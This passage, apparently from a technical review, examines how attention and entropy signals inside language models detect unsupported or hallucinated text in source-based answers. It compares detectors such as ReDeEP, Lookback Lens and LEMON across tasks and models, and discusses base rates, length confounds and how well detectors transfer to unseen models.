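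The paper does not specify which heads went into the average, so the result cannot show that the copying heads in particular attended to the passage. The result also comes from one small model released in 2023.

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their needle-in-a-haystack tests, where the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input when a model made up an answer. Both results can be true of the same response. If a retrieval head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, 0.03 to the right passage and 0.02 to the rest of the source, Wu and colleagues would record that it attended to the first token. Sun and colleagues compared only passages of the source, so they would record that it found the right one.

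### When memory outweighs the source

A model can retrieve the right information from the source and still get the answer wrong. Apart from a final rescaling, the score it gives each possible next token is a sum of contributions from the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the current token. The other contributions can therefore outweigh one that favors the correct token.

Suppose a notice says that a reading group meets on Tuesday. The model has written "The group meets on", and the next word can only be "Monday" or "Tuesday". The heads attend to "Tuesday" in the notice, but the feed-forward layers favour "Monday", perhaps because similar groups in the training data met on Mondays.

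| | "Tuesday" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Added by attention | 3 | 0 |
| Added by feed-forward layers | 0 | 8 |
| Total score | 3 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The model writes "Monday" with very low entropy, about 0.04 nats, and its attention is on the right word. Neither signal indicates a problem, even though the notice does not support the answer.

The notice did have an effect. Without it, both words would lose the contribution from attention, and "Tuesday" would have a probability of 0.03 per cent. The notice therefore made the correct day about 20 times as likely. A removal test that measured only the probability of "Monday" would not detect this, because that probability is above 99 per cent with or without the notice.

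ReDeEP might catch the error. If one feed-forward layer made the whole change after the heads had made their contribution, that layer's parametric knowledge score would be about 0.58, close to the maximum. The AARF correction could also fix the error by multiplying the attention contribution by 5 and the feed-forward contribution by 0.2, which gives "Tuesday" a score of 15 and "Monday" 1.6. But AARF amplifies whatever information the heads have retrieved, so if they had attended to the day of a different meeting in the same notice, it would make that wrong day more likely.

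#### Suppression by other heads

Sun and colleagues suggest copy suppression as another explanation. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described an attention head that lowers a word's score when the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. Such a head could cancel a copying head's contribution. This is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues did not identify suppressing heads in Llama 2 or test what happens without them.

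The two explanations predict different results from disabling a suppressing head. Suppose the feed-forward layers add only 2 points to "Monday". The model would then write "Tuesday" with a probability of 73 per cent. If a suppressing head removed the 3 points from "Tuesday", the model would instead write "Monday" with a probability of 88 per cent, and disabling that head would restore the right answer. When the feed-forward layers add 8 points, the model writes "Monday" whether or not any head suppresses "Tuesday".

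### What later studies confirmed and changed

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, calculated the chunk versions of both scores for Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, on questions about company financial reports. Both scores followed the same general pattern as in Llama 2, which belongs to a different model family. Every head had a higher external context score on grounded responses, and the later feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on unsupported ones. But the team found no link between the external scores and copying heads, so they used all the heads. The explanation based on copying heads therefore did not carry over to Qwen3-0.6b.

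Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the scores and tested it on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, with Qwen3-0.6b processing each answer alongside its source. It did about as well as on Qwen's own answers, with F1 scores of 75.4 and 74.7 out of 100. This is useful for checking closed models. As with CORTEX, though, the result shows how well an answer fits its source, not what information the model that wrote it used.

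*LUMINA* raises a related objection to ReDeEP, that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination without checking whether the scores measure use of the source and of memory. LUMINA replaces the parametric score with a measure of how late in its layers a model settles on its final choice of token, on the theory that a late decision reflects more input from memory. As this theory predicts, the measure was higher when models answered without documents than with them. LUMINA measures use of the source by swapping the documents, so neither measure relies on attention. Unsupported responses still tended to combine low use of the source with high use of memory, which broadly supports ReDeEP's account.

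Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, worried that two answers with the same meaning can get very different ReDeEP scores. The revised method calculates both scores from semantic entropy, which small classifiers estimate from the model's internal states. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3 to 10 per cent. But better detection doesn't show that the revised scores measure use of the source, an objection LUMINA also makes to them.

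*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations in long reports, presents the most direct challenge. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports from up to 15 documents and cited one document by number in each sentence. A larger Llama model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. The researchers then examined the internal states of the model that wrote the report at the citation number, such as the "1" in "Source: 1".

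ReDeEP associates unsupported text with strong activity in the feed-forward layers, but Dassen and colleagues found more of this activity when citations were correct. They also found that correct citations came with more attention to the first token, a pattern Wu and colleagues had observed when models made up answers. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers confirm what the model has read and that the first token helps it combine information.

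The conflict with ReDeEP may be smaller than it seems, because Dassen and colleagues measured the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds, whereas ReDeEP measures how much the prediction changes. In the reading-group example, suppose the feed-forward layers add their 8 points to "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". The added vector could be just as long, but the parametric knowledge score would fall from 0.58 to about 0.02 because the model already favoured "Tuesday". Strong feed-forward activity could therefore be harmful only when the model's memory disagrees with the source.

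Dassen and colleagues measured this agreement directly, as the cosine similarity between what attention adds and what the feed-forward layer adds. It was higher for correct citations in the 3B model but lower in the best classifier for the 8B model, which used only the quarter of the components most closely related to the labels. They interpret this as a change of strategy in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The data included only 93 incorrect citations from the smaller model and 107 from the larger one. Document numbers are also an odd choice for studying remembered facts, since the model could not have learned in training which document would be number 1.

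### More attention in wrong answers

Newer text models show more clearly that a model can attend to the right words and still answer wrongly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The relevant prompts here are those in which X was false. The user has just stated the belief, so a model that attends to the claim has the information it needs to answer correctly.

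All ten models gave the claim a larger share of their attention when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, and remained so after the researchers controlled for the claim's length. The measurement covers only the last token of the prompt, and it averages over all heads, so it cannot show what any particular head was doing. But a detector that used more attention to the claim as a sign of a correct answer would have been wrong on average for every model.

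*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the correct answer could be found inside models that had just given a wrong one. In one test with about 50 possible answers, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the model's final-layer state. When the model's output was wrong, the probe was right 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The researchers describe the information as present but not used.

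This result doesn't explain why the model failed, because a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. But it is evidence against the idea that the model must have lost information from the input before the final layer. If the same happened in the reading-group example, the final state would contain evidence for "Tuesday" even though the model wrote "Monday".

### Looking at the right object and describing it wrongly

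With models that read images, researchers can run a visual version of the test by marking the object that contains the answer and measuring the attention inside the marked area.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) gave questions about images to ten open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cap, and left the image in place. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. On photographs, the models still gave the right answer in 49.8 per cent of cases on average, and gave the answer implied by the false sentence in 46.0 per cent. With a neutral sentence in the same position, they were 94.3 per cent accurate.

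The models were usually still attending to the object. The researchers measured this in two models on 159 photographs by comparing attention per unit of area inside the object's bounding box with that in the rest of the image.

| Model | Kept the false claim | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 3.9 times | 3.8 times |

More attention to the object accompanied recovery in InternVL but made no difference in MiMo. Increasing attention to the image as the models wrote changed the recovery rate by only −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points. Training on examples that check the false claim against the image raised InternVL's recovery rate across photographs, charts and mathematics problems from 61.1 to 88.4 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for similar training without such checks. The models evidently had to be trained to compare what they had written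 with the image.

These results may not apply equally to documents. When Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose to 86 per cent. Models seem to correct a false claim much more easily from text than from an image, although the weakest model on this test recovered in only 52 per cent of cases with text.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of nearly identical pictures and asked what had changed. In some of the errors it illustrates, the attention map is centred on the object that changed, but the model describes the wrong change. In others, the model barely attends to the object. The paper does not count how often each kind of error occurs. GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed in 92.5 per cent of pairs but scored only 58.3 per cent on whether its reasoning matched the actual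 differences. Neither score measures attention, so we cannot tell from them how often the model attended to the right object but described the change wrongly.

Lv and colleagues' internal measurements resemble ReDeEP's. The feed-forward layers changed the model's state more sharply in unfaithful responses, while attention changed it by similar amounts in faithful and unfaithful ones. Their correction also increases attention to the image and weakens the feed-forward layers, and it changes how the model chooses words. It raised the reasoning score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent.

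Other work with images also finds that a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers attended more to the relevant region than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was right. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports the same result for models that read text from images of pages, a task closer to working from a document.

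Attending to the right place seems to help, but it isn't enough. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of multiple-choice visual puzzles, more attention to the correct option went with better performance (a correlation of 0.34). Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, the models were right only 35.7 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, they attended about equally to the correct option and the one they chose.

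### Measuring how common the failure is

None of these studies gives a reliable rate for current models working from documents. A better study would use a large sample of contradictions, where the source contains the correct fact, and keep additions such as the £40,000 separate. It would also include grounded statements from the same responses for comparison. With 1,000 contradictions, the margin of error on a figure like 77.5 per cent would be under 3 percentage points.

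The researchers would need to specify the heads in advance, leave out attention sinks, and record how much attention the relevant passage received as well as whether it received the most. They would then need to test whether the passage affected the output. In the reading-group example, they could change "Tuesday" in the notice to "Thursday" and measure the probability of each day at the point where the model wrote "Monday".

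| Attention to the day in the notice | Effect of changing it to "Thursday" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | The model missed the passage |
| High | None | The information was lost or suppressed |
| High | "Thursday" becomes more likely but "Monday" still wins | Memory outweighed the source |
| Low | "Thursday" becomes more likely but "Monday" still wins | The information arrived indirectly and was outweighed |

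Disabling the attention heads suspected of suppression would help explain the cases in the second row. If "Tuesday" then became more likely, suppression would be a better explanation than loss. Weakening the feed-forward layers by a realistic amount would test the memory explanation.

The study should cover several families of models and more than one size, since the role of copying heads differs between Llama 2 and Qwen3. Outside researchers could run it on models with public weights, but only the developers could run it on closed models, because the experiments require reading and changing the attention weights.

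## How well the signals detect unsupported text across tasks and models

Researchers usually test their detectors on different sets of responses, so the most informative comparisons come from running several detectors on the same text. Kuleshova and colleagues compared INTRYGUE, their combination of entropy and attention, with other detectors on RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and the two smaller Llama 2 models. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

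| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Attention, with labelled examples | 0.71–0.76 | 0.49–0.60 |
| ReDeEP | Attention and feed-forward layers | 0.63–0.72 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Highest token entropy | Entropy | 0.62–0.67 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Mean token entropy | Entropy | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.53–0.62 | 0.52–0.57 |
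| Sequence probability | Chosen tokens | 0.67–0.75 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Perplexity | Chosen tokens, adjusted for length | 0.46–0.64 | 0.48–0.52 |
| INTRYGUE | Entropy and attention | 0.72–0.77 | 0.60–0.69 |

Lookback Lens scored higher than both measures of token entropy on question answering with all three models, but lower than both on news summaries. No detector reached a score of 0.70 on summaries. Small gaps between detectors mean little, because a detector's score often varied by 0.03 to 0.08 between runs. Kuleshova and colleagues trained Lookback Lens only on the data they used to tune the other methods, which may have been too little for a regression with over a thousand inputs.

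The ranking of the signals changed again on CoQA, where answers are typically two to five words long. Mean entropy scored 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.79 for Qwen3 8B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, while Lookback Lens scored 0.62–0.70. In a three-word answer, nearly every token is part of the claim, so averaging entropy over the tokens does little harm. On XSum summaries by the same three models, mean entropy fell to 0.57–0.65 and Lookback Lens to 0.56 or 0.57.

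GPT-4o supplied the labels for CoQA and XSum. In a check on CoQA, about 81 per cent of its labels matched those that three people had settled on. Even a perfect detector would score below 1 against labels with that many errors.

### Length as a hidden clue

Sequence probability seems to work surprisingly well on question answering for such a simple measure. Length probably explains much of this, because the probability of a response shrinks with every token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the negative log-probability is 5.3 for a 50-token answer and 21.1 for a 200-token answer, while the perplexity is 1.11 for both. Longer answers also have more room for error, so a detector that just flagged long answers would often be right.

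The results fit this explanation. On question answering, sequence probability scored 0.69 and 0.67 for the two Llama 2 models, but perplexity, which removes the effect of length, scored only 0.48 and 0.46. The answers varied widely in length, with 95 per cent of those from the 7-billion-parameter model falling between 68 and 319 words. Its summaries varied less, from 34 to 120 words, and sequence probability scored 0.51 on them.

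The highest token entropy in a response also tends to increase with the response's length. Anyone who tests a detector on whole responses should therefore report how well word count alone does on the same data.

### Scores from mixed tasks

Sun and colleagues reported better results for ReDeEP than Kuleshova and colleagues later found. Sun's team also tested it on Dolly, a second dataset with accurate source passages, which covers summarisation, question answering and information extraction. The table gives AUROCs from their paper.

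| Detector | Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Entropy worked better on Dolly for Llama 2 and better on RAGTruth for Llama 3, so its performance depends on the combination of model and dataset. SAPLMA, the detector based on hidden states, scored about 0.7 on RAGTruth but only 0.54 and 0.50 on Dolly.

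For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP scored 0.73 or 0.75 on RAGTruth in Sun and colleagues' tests, but 0.63 on question answering and 0.59 on summaries in Kuleshova and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues combined RAGTruth's three tasks into a single score, which can matter a lot because error rates differ widely between tasks. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) gives the number of faulty responses for each task in the test set. They make up 64 per cent of the business descriptions, 18 per cent of the answers and 23 per cent of the news summaries.

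A detector that flagged every business description and nothing else would catch 579 of the 943 faulty responses and wrongly flag 321 of the 1,757 sound ones, for an AUROC of 0.72. That figure covers all six models in RAGTruth, so it is not directly comparable with the scores for Llama 2 7B, and it doesn't show that ReDeEP recognises tasks. But business descriptions differ from answers and news summaries in layout, length and vocabulary, and almost any internal measurement could reflect those differences. Scoring each task separately prevents them from raising the AUROC.

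### Contradictory passages and missing knowledge

Which signal works best depends on the kind of error as well as the kind of task. Hajji and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was the best detector of what they call extrinsic errors, while scores that include attention to the input were better at detecting intrinsic ones.

The study's use of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" limits what its result shows about grounding. The extrinsic tests supply no source and ask about facts from Wikipedia or about things that do not exist. The intrinsic tests supply a passage that contradicts itself, conflicts with common knowledge or lacks the answer. The result does not show that attention detects contradictions better than additions, because an answer invented to fill a gap in a passage is itself an addition.

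Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. This could happen if the library notice gave the reopening date as 20 June in one sentence and 27 June in another, and the model always picked the first. On passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy scored 0.47 for Qwen2.5 7B, mean token entropy scored 0.51, and the best attention-based method scored 0.72.

Hajji and colleagues tested a version of RAUQ, a score that combines token probabilities with attention to the preceding token. They replaced this attention with the average attention to the input, which raised the AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.72. Averaging over all earlier tokens, including the model's own, also gave 0.72, so it is hard to credit the result to attention to the source in particular. The average weight over a 100-token input can be at most 0.01, which is too small to change the score much. Without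 the attention term, the score is close to perplexity, which had an AUROC of only 0.50. Another part of the formula may explain the gap, perhaps its treatment of the first token. The researchers also chose RAUQ's weighting on the same benchmarks they used to compare the methods.

### Finding the unsupported words

To test whether attention can show a reviewer which words to check, Ogasa and Arase had Llama 3 8B read RAGTruth responses written by other models and used its attention to classify each token as grounded or not. Lookback Lens did very badly, with best F1 scores (out of 100) of 20.5 on question answering, 0.6 on business descriptions and 0 on news summaries. They found that it had overfitted to the majority class, so it classified almost every token as grounded.

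A classifier with a low F1 can still have a much better AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks tokens. Suppose a classifier gives every unsupported token a 0.15 probability of being unsupported and every grounded token 0.04. Its AUROC is 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags nothing and its F1 is 0. Classifiers learn to give low probabilities like these when errors are rare. The F1 scores show that Lookback Lens was useless as trained, but a lower cut-off might have recovered some of the signal.

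Ogasa and Arase's own detector measures how attention is distributed among the tokens of the response, and its classifier takes neighbouring tokens into account. The best versions scored 56 on question answering, 55 on business descriptions and 45 on summaries. Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to mark the errors directly, scored 60, 50 and 42. Adding lookback ratios to their detector did not improve it. But their classifier is far more flexible than the regression in Lookback Lens, so comparing the two detectors cannot show that attention within the response is a better signal than attention to the source.

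Entropy also does poorly at this finer scale. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) present HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and labelled 15 per cent of them as false. They then used 17 open models to compute uncertainty scores for the biographies, so the entropy comes from those models and not from ChatGPT. The biographies had no source, so the test concerns truth rather than grounding.

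With Llama 3 8B as the reader, entropy had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold with the best F1, it caught 86 per cent of the false units, but only 17 per cent of its flags were correct. Flagging every unit would catch all the false ones, and 15 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Part of the trouble is that false words were more common late in a sentence, making up 9 per cent of the first six words and 36 per cent of the last six. The readers' uncertainty, however, tended to fall over the course of a sentence, much as entropy did in the summarisers that Xu, Desai and Durrett studied. Names are also a problem, because they are often hard to predict even when they are right.

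The best method, Focus, scored 0.78, and 38 per cent of its flags were correct. It checks only keywords and passes uncertainty forward along attention weights, so a word becomes more uncertain if it attends to an uncertain word. The keyword filter probably accounts for some of the improvement on its own, because nouns in these biographies were false about three times as often as prepositions. Using a larger reader rarely changed the score by more than 0.01.

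### Rare errors and false alarms

Low precision is expected when errors are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of the spans in a set of summaries are unsupported, and a detector catches 70 per cent of these but flags 20 per cent of the grounded spans. In 1,000 spans, it catches 35 of the 50 unsupported ones and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 grounded ones. Only 35 of its 225 flags, about 16 per cent, are correct.

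If this detector only marks text as flagged or not flagged, its AUROC is 0.75, which is higher than most of Kuleshova and colleagues' results on RAGTruth. The next table applies the same detector to text with different error rates.

| Spans that are unsupported | Correct flags per 1,000 spans | False alarms per 1,000 spans | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 70% |
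| 15% | 105 | 170 | 38% |
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 1% | 7 | 198 | 3% |

Although the AUROC is 0.75 in every row, a detector that seems helpful on a model from 2023 could annoy the users of a more accurate one, because a larger share of its flags would be wrong. If the model's error rate were 5 per cent, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 20 to about 3.7 per cent of grounded spans for half its flags to be right.

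The flags might still be useful to a reviewer, who could find 70 per cent of the errors by checking the 225 flagged spans, less than a quarter of the total. The other 775 spans would contain 15 errors, a rate of about 2 per cent. The flags would be a poor basis for deleting text automatically, because 190 of the 225 deletions would remove something the source supports.

Ogasa and Arase found that F1 fell as unsupported tokens became rarer. One version of their detector scored 59 on question answering, 63 on business descriptions and 54 on summaries when between 6 and 8 per cent of tokens were unsupported, but 28, 33 and 0 respectively when fewer than 2 per cent were.

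### Earlier comparisons in machine translation

Translation researchers had already faced an extreme form of this problem, since earlier work had put the rate of hallucinated translations at between 0.2 and 2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred flags from the detector above would be correct.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched about 1.3 million German sentences and their English translations. Professional translators checked 3,415 translations that at least one detector had flagged. Sixty per cent were correct, and only 294 were hallucinations.

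Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best detector that did not need a human translation for comparison was the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, which ranks text in the same order as perplexity. They also tested two attention measures that earlier researchers had designed to detect when nearly all the attention goes to the marker at the end of the source sentence.

- The share of attention on the end marker failed. Almost every translation it flagged was correct, which makes sense if the marker is an attention sink.
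- The share of source words that received very little attention came second overall, but most of the hallucinations it found also had low log-probability.

Two measures of the same supposed warning sign gave very different results, and the simple probability score made the better one largely redundant. Perplexity probably does so badly on RAGTruth because the errors there are less severe. Guerreiro and colleagues counted a translation as hallucinated only if it was detached from its source, like "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view. They did not count a wrong name or date. Most RAGTruth errors are a few words in an otherwise sound response, and an average over the whole response hides them.

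Guerreiro and colleagues also found that most of the hallucinations were unstable. They took 200 translations that the log-probability score had flagged, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the model, and kept the one that a quality-scoring model rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent. An imprecise detector can be good enough when a false alarm only means generating the text again.

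In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much each source token contributed to the output, which is a closer measure of influence than raw attention weights. On human-labelled translations from English to Chinese and German to English, their detector beat strong classifiers based on translation quality scores or large pretrained models.

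### Moving to an unseen model

A detector trained on one model's attention heads may be useless on another's. *LEMON* compares Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, each of which has 32 layers of 32 heads. When both models processed the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04.

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose the informative head comes first and has a ratio of 0.8, and the head beside it has a ratio of 0.2. A regression that gives the first position a weight of +4 and the second −3 returns 2.6. For an otherwise identical model with the two heads swapped, the same regression returns −1.6.

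LEMON is a neural network whose output does not depend on this order. It works on a graph in which each node is a token and carries that token's probability. Each edge represents the attention between two tokens and carries one weight for every head in every layer. The network applies the same operations to every head, passes information forward along the edges, and scores each token as the language model writes it.

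The main test covered all three RAGTruth tasks and six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers tested LEMON on each model after training it on the other five. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters labelled the responses that had no human labels.

| Detector, tested on a model absent from its training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
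| Lookback Lens, after matching up similar heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.514 |

Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier did little better than guessing, and matching similar heads recovered only part of the lost performance. Chuang and colleagues had more success moving Lookback Lens between two sizes of Llama 2, but they first fitted a conversion from one model's ratios to the other's.

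LEMON's full network averaged an AUROC of 0.694. A version without token probabilities averaged 0.656, and one with probabilities but no attention averaged 0.645, so the two signals seem to contain partly different information about errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.694 would still produce many false alarms on text with few errors.

The researchers also used LEMON to stop a response as soon as an error seemed likely, showing the user only the text before it. Averaged over stricter and looser stopping rules, 8.9 per cent of the text shown was hallucinated, compared with 12.3 per cent when token probability was used to decide where to stop.

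### Reading the text with another model

A detector can avoid the problem of transfer between models, and the need for access to the model that wrote the text, by always using the same open model as a reader. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each reader processed a source and a finished response in a single pass, and a group of trained classifiers combined 18 kinds of measurement. These included how much attention each head gave to the source, how widely that attention was spread, activity in the feed-forward layers, and how much vocabulary the response shared with the source.

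On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader was between 0.81 and 0.84. Reader size hardly mattered; the smallest scored 0.825 and the largest 0.837. Singh and colleagues compare this with ReDeEP's 0.73, but their system has several advantages. They trained it on thousands of labelled RAGTruth responses, and one of its inputs is the output of a separate hallucination checker. They also combined the three tasks, which can inflate the score, and included the ratio of response length to source length as an input, which could help the system tell the tasks apart.

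Another reason for doubt is that, in training, they cut each source to its first 1,200 characters, or roughly 300 tokens. Ogasa and Arase count an average of 400 tokens per RAGTruth source for question answering and more than 700 for the other two tasks. The missing part will often contain the facts that support a response, and a classifier that still scores well on such examples must be relying partly on something other than a comparison with those facts.

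The system's AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten tests that Singh and colleagues had kept out of training. Six to nine of the signals, depending on the reader, changed direction, so that values associated with errors in the earlier data were now associated with grounded text. The researchers attribute this to the new collection's longer sources, which average about 3,000 characters. For example, the share of vocabulary that a response has in common with its source falls as the source gets longer, however faithful the response is.

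On the same collection, all seven readers were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than MiniCheck, the model that Soudani and colleagues used to check answers against documents. MiniCheck is trained to judge directly whether a document supports a claim. If a system will run a second model anyway, such a checker may be the better choice.

Singh and colleagues found that the two kinds of attention measurement accounted for over 88 per cent of the total input importance in one of their classifiers. This figure overstates the evidence for attention, because those measurements include a separate value for every head and so make up about 96 per cent of the inputs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reader.

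### Access to the signals in deployed models

Outsiders can measure attention only in a model whose internals are open. Kuleshova and colleagues say INTRYGUE cannot run on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Token probabilities are sometimes available for closed models, and Or used them from GPT-4o-mini, but each provider decides whether to offer them.

An interface may also return only the most probable tokens, which leaves the entropy uncertain. Suppose it lists three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.86 nats to the entropy. The total is 1.09 nats if a single token holds the remaining 0.1, but 2.24 nats if 100,000 tokens share it equally. A detector that relies on small differences in entropy cannot work with a range that wide, although the probability of the chosen token remains exact.

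Reading attention weights slows generation, even for people who run the model themselves. Fast attention code computes the weights in small blocks and discards them, so a detector that needs the full set has to use slower code. *LEMON* reports that its monitoring added 6 to 8 per cent to the time per token for Llama 2 13B on one RAGTruth question, mostly from extracting attention and updating the graph. A source a hundred times longer has a hundred times as many weights to read for every new token, so the slowdown for long documents could be much larger.

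Some newer designs also give the detectors less to measure. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that can attend to the whole input and layers that attend only to nearby tokens. When the source is out of a local layer's range, that layer's heads give it no weight, whether or not the text is grounded. A lookback ratio from such a head would be zero for every token, and an average over all heads would fall for a reason unrelated to hallucination. Singh and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B did well as a reader partly because its attention to the source is concentrated in the global layers. Their shortened sources probably fit within the local layers' range, so the result is weak evidence about long documents. Kuleshova and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether INTRYGUE would work on designs other than the standard transformer.

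Models that reason at length before answering could cause a similar problem, because they can take a grounded fact from their own reasoning without attending to the source again.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. Kuleshova and colleagues tested models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and LEMON's test models had 135 million to 13 billion. The largest models in these comparisons, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, were both released in 2024, and Yeh and colleagues used them only to read biographies written by ChatGPT. The finding that the reading model's size makes little difference therefore does not show how a large model's own signals behave while it writes. None of these comparisons measures the entropy or attention of a current frontier model as it departs from a source.
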